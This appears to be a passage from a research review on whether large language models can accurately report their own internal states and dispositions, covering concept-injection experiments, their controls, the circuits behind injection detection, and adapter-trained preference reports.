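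If the question is whether asking the model is worthwhile, the outsider should also be allowed to run it. Predictions of single short answers then have little value, because the outsider can get the answer by running the model once. Reports of rates could save more work. An outsider may need about 100 trials to estimate how often a model gives in to users, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and one accurate report could replace them all. Even if training the model to make such reports took as much compute as 100,000 trials, it would recoup that compute after about 1,000 questions. But the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were poor at reporting such rates when asked directly.

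## What measurements inside the model add

Even if a model clearly outperformed a well-matched sibling at describing itself, we would not know how it produced its descriptions. Researchers disagree about whether behavioral experiments can answer that question. Singh and colleagues think accuracy alone cannot. They want experiments in which the rival accounts predict different reports, backed by evidence about the process that produces the reports. They compare the problem to research on whether animals know when they are uncertain, where skeptics found simpler explanations for the animals' behavior and progress required evidence from the brain as well as behavior.

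Measurements inside a model can't replace behavioral experiments. Atkinson and colleagues point out that researchers can validate an internal measure of truthful reporting only if they already know, in some cases, which reports are true.

### Injecting a concept

Much of the internal evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything. Jack Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activity at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a vector *v*. During the test, he changed the layer's activity from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the injection. He told the model that he would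 inject a "thought" on half of the trials and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by writing about bread for no apparent reason and then inferring from its own text that it had been tampered with. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

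Most attempts still failed. Models often missed weak injections, while strong ones took over the answer or turned it into gibberish. In one case, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

Whether the model says it detects an injected thought matters more than whether it can name the thought. Adding the pattern for bread obviously makes a model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model claim that someone has injected a thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Morris and Plunkett therefore consider yes/no detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces a true report by a route that avoids the state described. Lindsey infers that the model must register something about its state before it can answer "yes",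 but acknowledges that he has not shown this directly.

### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models and scored detection and naming separately. The table shows the best layer for each, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False claims without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
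| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

Zero false claims in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but that is still far below 53.9%.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things, rather than concepts similar to the injected one, as we would expect if detecting an injection gave the model access to its content. Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer barely changed how often it detected one, but Qwen then mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer. This suggests that Qwen names the right concept partly because the injection keeps making that word more likely during the answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern,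 a real signal that something is unusual followed by a made-up description of what it is, to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that some information about the content survives. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. The Qwen model they studied denied the injection in its answers, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection. An accurate explanation of AI introspection in the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. The explanation also raised the information that the recovered concepts carried about the nine injected ones from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry 3.17 bits, so the model did better than chance but fell well short of perfect. Lederman and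 Mahowald reply that traces of an injection may persist without being available to whatever mechanism detects it.

### Could injection simply produce "yes"?

Lindsey checked whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum analysis of 14 open models, objects that counting answers can hide a large shift toward "yes". Suppose injection raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3 on every question. If the log-odds start at −2 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If they start at −8 for the question of whether the Earth is flat, the probability rises only from 0.03% to 0.7%, so the control appears to show no effect.

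In the analysis, injection shifted answers to factual questions about as much, on average, as answers to questions about detection, although some models showed a large difference and others showed a difference in the opposite direction. Injection tended to weaken answers the model had been confident in. Models were also no more likely to say they detected a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was unrelated.

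The last result fits Lederman and Mahowald's account well. The first is harder to reconcile with their controls, in which injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple questions. Their more elaborate controls revealed a bias that depended on the question. At one layer and strength, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it also claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed this about itself. Its reports about itself were clearly more frequent than all these false claims only at certain layers. An average over many layers could therefore miss a real effect, but a researcher looking at a single layer without these controls could easily mistake a bias for introspection.

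### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their internal activity or only notice that something is odd. They added a third condition, called "gaslight", in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but did not change its internal activity.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified the prompt manipulation as an injection when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". This mistake is minor, since neither answer described what had happened. The more informative test added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but also failed with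 three.

Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence while separately naming a concept injected as they read it. So models can distinguish an injected concept from the text, at least when the question tells them which to report. Singh and colleagues' test is harder because it asks models to identify the cause of an unusual state. A person may know that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. Singh and colleagues accept this point and conclude only that the models' reports give no evidence of tracking internal interventions specifically, not that the models lack introspection. They add that a model might pass the test without second-order computation.

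### The circuit behind the detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma3-27B detects injections. The researchers found "gate" features in the later layers that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress the same gates. For example, granite activates carriers related to geological terms, and constellations activate carriers related to astronomical ones.

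When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during injections to test their role, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into a normal one, Gemma claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

The circuit cannot be a simple push toward "yes", because injecting a vector and injecting its opposite can both produce a "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. Any disturbance may still weaken a confident "no". Many gate features are active around negative answers in general, so the circuit may partly work by disturbing a habitual denial. That would be a less impressive kind of self-monitoring, though detection would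 still depend on the model's internal state.

The ability to detect injections appeared only after a particular kind of training. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, detection became selective after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In the researchers' own version of this training, the detection rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 14.4 percentage points, but by only 0.6 points when they shuffled the preference data. Training on the preferred answers alone also failed to produce selective detection.

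Gemma also detected more than it normally reported. Removing the activity associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from zero to 7.3%. A fixed vector trained on 400 concepts raised detection of 100 new ones by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. This is a form of transferred self-report. Like the fixed vectors that Shenoy and colleagues tried, this vector could not itself detect anything. The researchers think it mainly made the model more likely to report what its existing mechanisms had detected. Report training could work similarly for dispositions.

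### From momentary states to dispositions

Concept injection shows that some of a model's reports depend on its internal state, but it doesn't show this for reports about dispositions. An injected concept is a momentary disturbance, while a disposition is a tendency across many prompts, so a model may be able to detect the first without being able to report the second accurately.

A mechanism that detects anomalies is particularly unlikely to help with native dispositions. If a model has always favored the first hotel in a list, that is normal for it and should not register as an anomaly. Lederman and Mahowald say that models may know their preferences through other mechanisms.

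Atkinson and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They trained Qwen3-32B with an adapter on the choices of 100 characters and on no reports. Partway through training, the model's reports correlated only about .25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, that correlation had reached .83, while its choices had improved only from .82 to .92. The researchers could therefore compare two versions of the model that behaved similarly but differed greatly in how well they described their behavior.

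Researchers removed the adapter from successive groups of layers to find where it stored the preferences. In the later version, the removal affected choices and reports five or six layers earlier in the network. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, could not report its preferences accurately when all its layers were trained, but did much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 were. Training that left out the first layers never produced accurate reports. The researchers suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the model's existing verbal mechanisms to use. Gemma-4-31B did not show the same delay during training, but its accurate version also stored preferences in early layers.

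The researchers next trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair was built on the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other on the later version. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those based on the later version reported accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to choices and to reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in the others.

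These estimates are approximate, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the components that mattered most for choices and tested the model's reports, then switched on only those that mattered most for reports and tested its choices. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Choices and accurate reports apparently rely on some of the same parameters, which is evidence against the description being stored entirely apart from the preference.

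The measure separates groups of models better than it separates individual models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their averages and spreads imply that a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. An accurate model with a low score may be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a different source.

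The accurate reporters were also all built on the later checkpoint and the inaccurate ones on the earlier, so the shared parameters might reflect longer training in general. Comparing characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but the correlation there between shared computation and accuracy was only .197 (95% interval .006 to .375). The researchers call this a sign of life, which seems fair. They also studied only adapters that had learned simple preferences with five weights.

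Simulation could produce the same result, because the report prompt again displayed two options, and a model that silently chose between them would use the same parameters it uses for choosing. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character. By the calculation used earlier for the condo experiment, simulating one choice per report would give a correlation of about .84, close to the .83 they observed, although real simulations would contain errors. Preferences that take effect too late in the network would also leave a simulating model too few layers to turn its choice into numbers.

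### What each explanation predicts inside the model

Each explanation predicts something different inside the model, and researchers have looked for some of these signatures.

| Explanation | Predicted internal signature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | The model computes an answer before the report, and changing that answer changes the report | Experiments on prefilled answers show that reports can use a stored intention. Nobody seems to have published the direct test on self-prediction. |
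| Wording cue | The input embeddings are enough to recover the report | Singh and colleagues recovered labels based on models' activity this way, but did not test reports of trained preferences. |
| General knowledge or template | The same direction in activity determines the answer across models, whatever their dispositions | Studies of risk and insecure code found vectors specific to each behavior. They did not compare answer directions across models with opposite dispositions. |
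| Stored self-description | The model retrieves a fact that researchers can remove without changing its choices | Atkinson and colleagues found shared parameters in accurate reporters, but did not try to remove a description alone. |

Finding one of these signatures would not always show which explanation is correct. Models from the same family may share a direction for "large number" or "yes" because expressing an answer requires one. To support the template explanation, researchers would have to show that the question alone determines how far the activity moves in that direction, even when the model's disposition is changed.

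A stored description is hard to isolate because fine-tuning puts both the preference and any description of it into the same network. If every attempt to erase the description also damaged the model's choices, the two would probably share a source. But the report might still be a side effect of that source, as with Bozoukov and colleagues' single vectors.

Atkinson and colleagues' method could help distinguish simulation from the other possible explanations. Researchers could repeat the measurements with two identical options in the report prompt, as in the identical-condo test. If the reports remained accurate and still depended on the same parameters as real choices, simulating the displayed choice could not explain them. If accuracy fell sharply, simulation would become the leading explanation for the shared parameters.
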